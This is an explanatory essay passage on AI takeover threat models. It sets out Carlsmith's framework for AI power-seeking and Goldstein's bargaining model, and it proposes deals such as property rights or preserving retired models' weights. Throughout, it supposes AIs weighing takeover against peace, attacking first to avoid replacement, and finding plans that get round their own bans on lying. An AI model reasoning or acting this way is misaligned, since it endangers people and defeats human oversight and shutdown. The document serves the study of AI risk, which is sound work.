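The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this choice more fully in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). An AI must be able to plan and stick to its plans, care about what happens in the world, and care about a long enough period for a takeover to serve its goals. It then compares its best takeover plan with its best peaceful alternative. Four of the five factors Carlsmith identifies in this comparison correspond to *p*, *W*, *L* and *S*. The fifth is inhibition, meaning how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

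Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk assumes that takeover would be very easy. An AI that values victory at 100, peace at 98 and failure at 0 will try to take over if it is 99 per cent sure of winning. Almost any aim could then lead to takeover. Bostrom imagined an AI that had to make at least one paperclip and took over the world to keep checking that it had made one. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of this example shows how easy Bostrom expected takeover to be.

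Without overwhelming technology, an AI would be less likely to succeed, and the methods available might ruin what it wanted to control. Carlsmith compares this to someone who would gladly accept a peaceful kingdom but can only take it by turning it into a nuclear wasteland. If the damage cuts the value of winning from 100 to 50, an AI that values peace at 60 will never attack, and one that values peace at 10 will need a 20 per cent chance of success instead of 10 per cent. Needing allies also raises the chance of success an AI would require. If five equal AIs must share a prize worth 100, each gets 20, and one that values peace at 10 needs a 50 per cent chance.

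An AI with more workable plans would also have a better chance of getting around its inhibitions, because one of those plans might avoid the acts it disliked or meet its own definition of not lying.

Besides helping an AI win, overwhelming technology therefore makes an attempt worthwhile for AIs with much weaker motives. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would not need such technology to win, an AI that lacked it might still decide to leave people alone.

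A more pessimistic commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects AIs to share almost none of our values and to see almost no value in the best peaceful alternative. Such an AI would not hold back for the sake of peace, though it might wait for better odds. Nobody has measured how much an AI values being left in peace, so we can't use the rule to predict when a real one would act.

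### Bargains that could make peace worth more

If an AI's willingness to attack depends on how it values peace, people could offer it something to make peace more attractive. Goldstein studies such offers using a standard model of why countries fight. He considers one or more AIs about as powerful as humanity, and assumes that the two sides are competing for a fixed stock of resources. War destroys a fraction *d* of the stock, and the winner takes the rest.

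If the AI side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of the total to each side. Any agreement that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both than fighting. In the decision rule, *W* is 80, *L* is 0 and *S* is the AI's share under the agreement. An AI offered 40 per cent would prefer war only if its chance of winning were above 50 per cent.

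Most disputes end without a war because such agreements usually exist. Goldstein thinks AIs and people would often fail to reach one or keep it, for three reasons.

The two sides might disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each will demand at least 56 per cent of what is at stake, and there isn't enough to satisfy both. AI abilities are hard to measure, and test scores don't show who would win a war. Many people might also assume that an AI would never fight, and so see no need to offer it anything.

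The balance of power could also shift. Suppose people would win four times out of five today, but the AI would win four times out of five in a few years. Fighting today is worth 64 per cent of the total to people. After the shift, the AI could demand at least 64 per cent, leaving people at most 36. It might promise not to, but nothing would make it keep the promise, so people would have a reason to attack first. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. An AI that expected such an attack might try to strike first. Some compromises, such as letting an AI improve itself or giving people a reliable off-switch, would themselves shift power.

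Finally, the two sides might lack natural stopping points once fighting began. Human enemies can agree to stop at a river or spare each other's cities. Goldstein suggests creating such limits, for example by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computer cluster that people would destroy if AIs attacked the city.

He also proposes giving AIs property rights, the right to make contracts and a role in democratic politics, so that they would gain from trade and lose those gains by fighting. This could raise *S* a great deal, but it might also raise *p*. For example, an AI that values peace at 10 and has a 5 per cent chance of taking over would stay peaceful. If people gave it enough money and computing power to raise the value of peace to 30, but these also raised its chance of success to 40 per cent, it would no longer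 stay peaceful.

It would be safer to offer an AI something it couldn't use to fight. A developer might promise to store the weights of any AI it retired and run it again later, unless the AI had tried to seize power. In the earlier example, the AI with an 80 per cent chance of replacement attacked because waiting was worth only 16. If it valued that promise at 20, waiting would be worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32, and its 30 per cent chance of winning would no longer be enough to justify an attack. The AI would have to believe the promise, though, and companies so far have little experience of making promises to their models.

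All of this applies only while the two sides can seriously hurt each other. Goldstein says his model doesn't apply to a much stronger AI, just as it doesn't explain why people step on anthills. A bargain with today's AI might therefore last only until a far stronger one replaced it. He recommends limiting how fast AI abilities grow, which would keep the two sides close enough in power for bargaining to work, but the AI would have to accept a limit on its own power.
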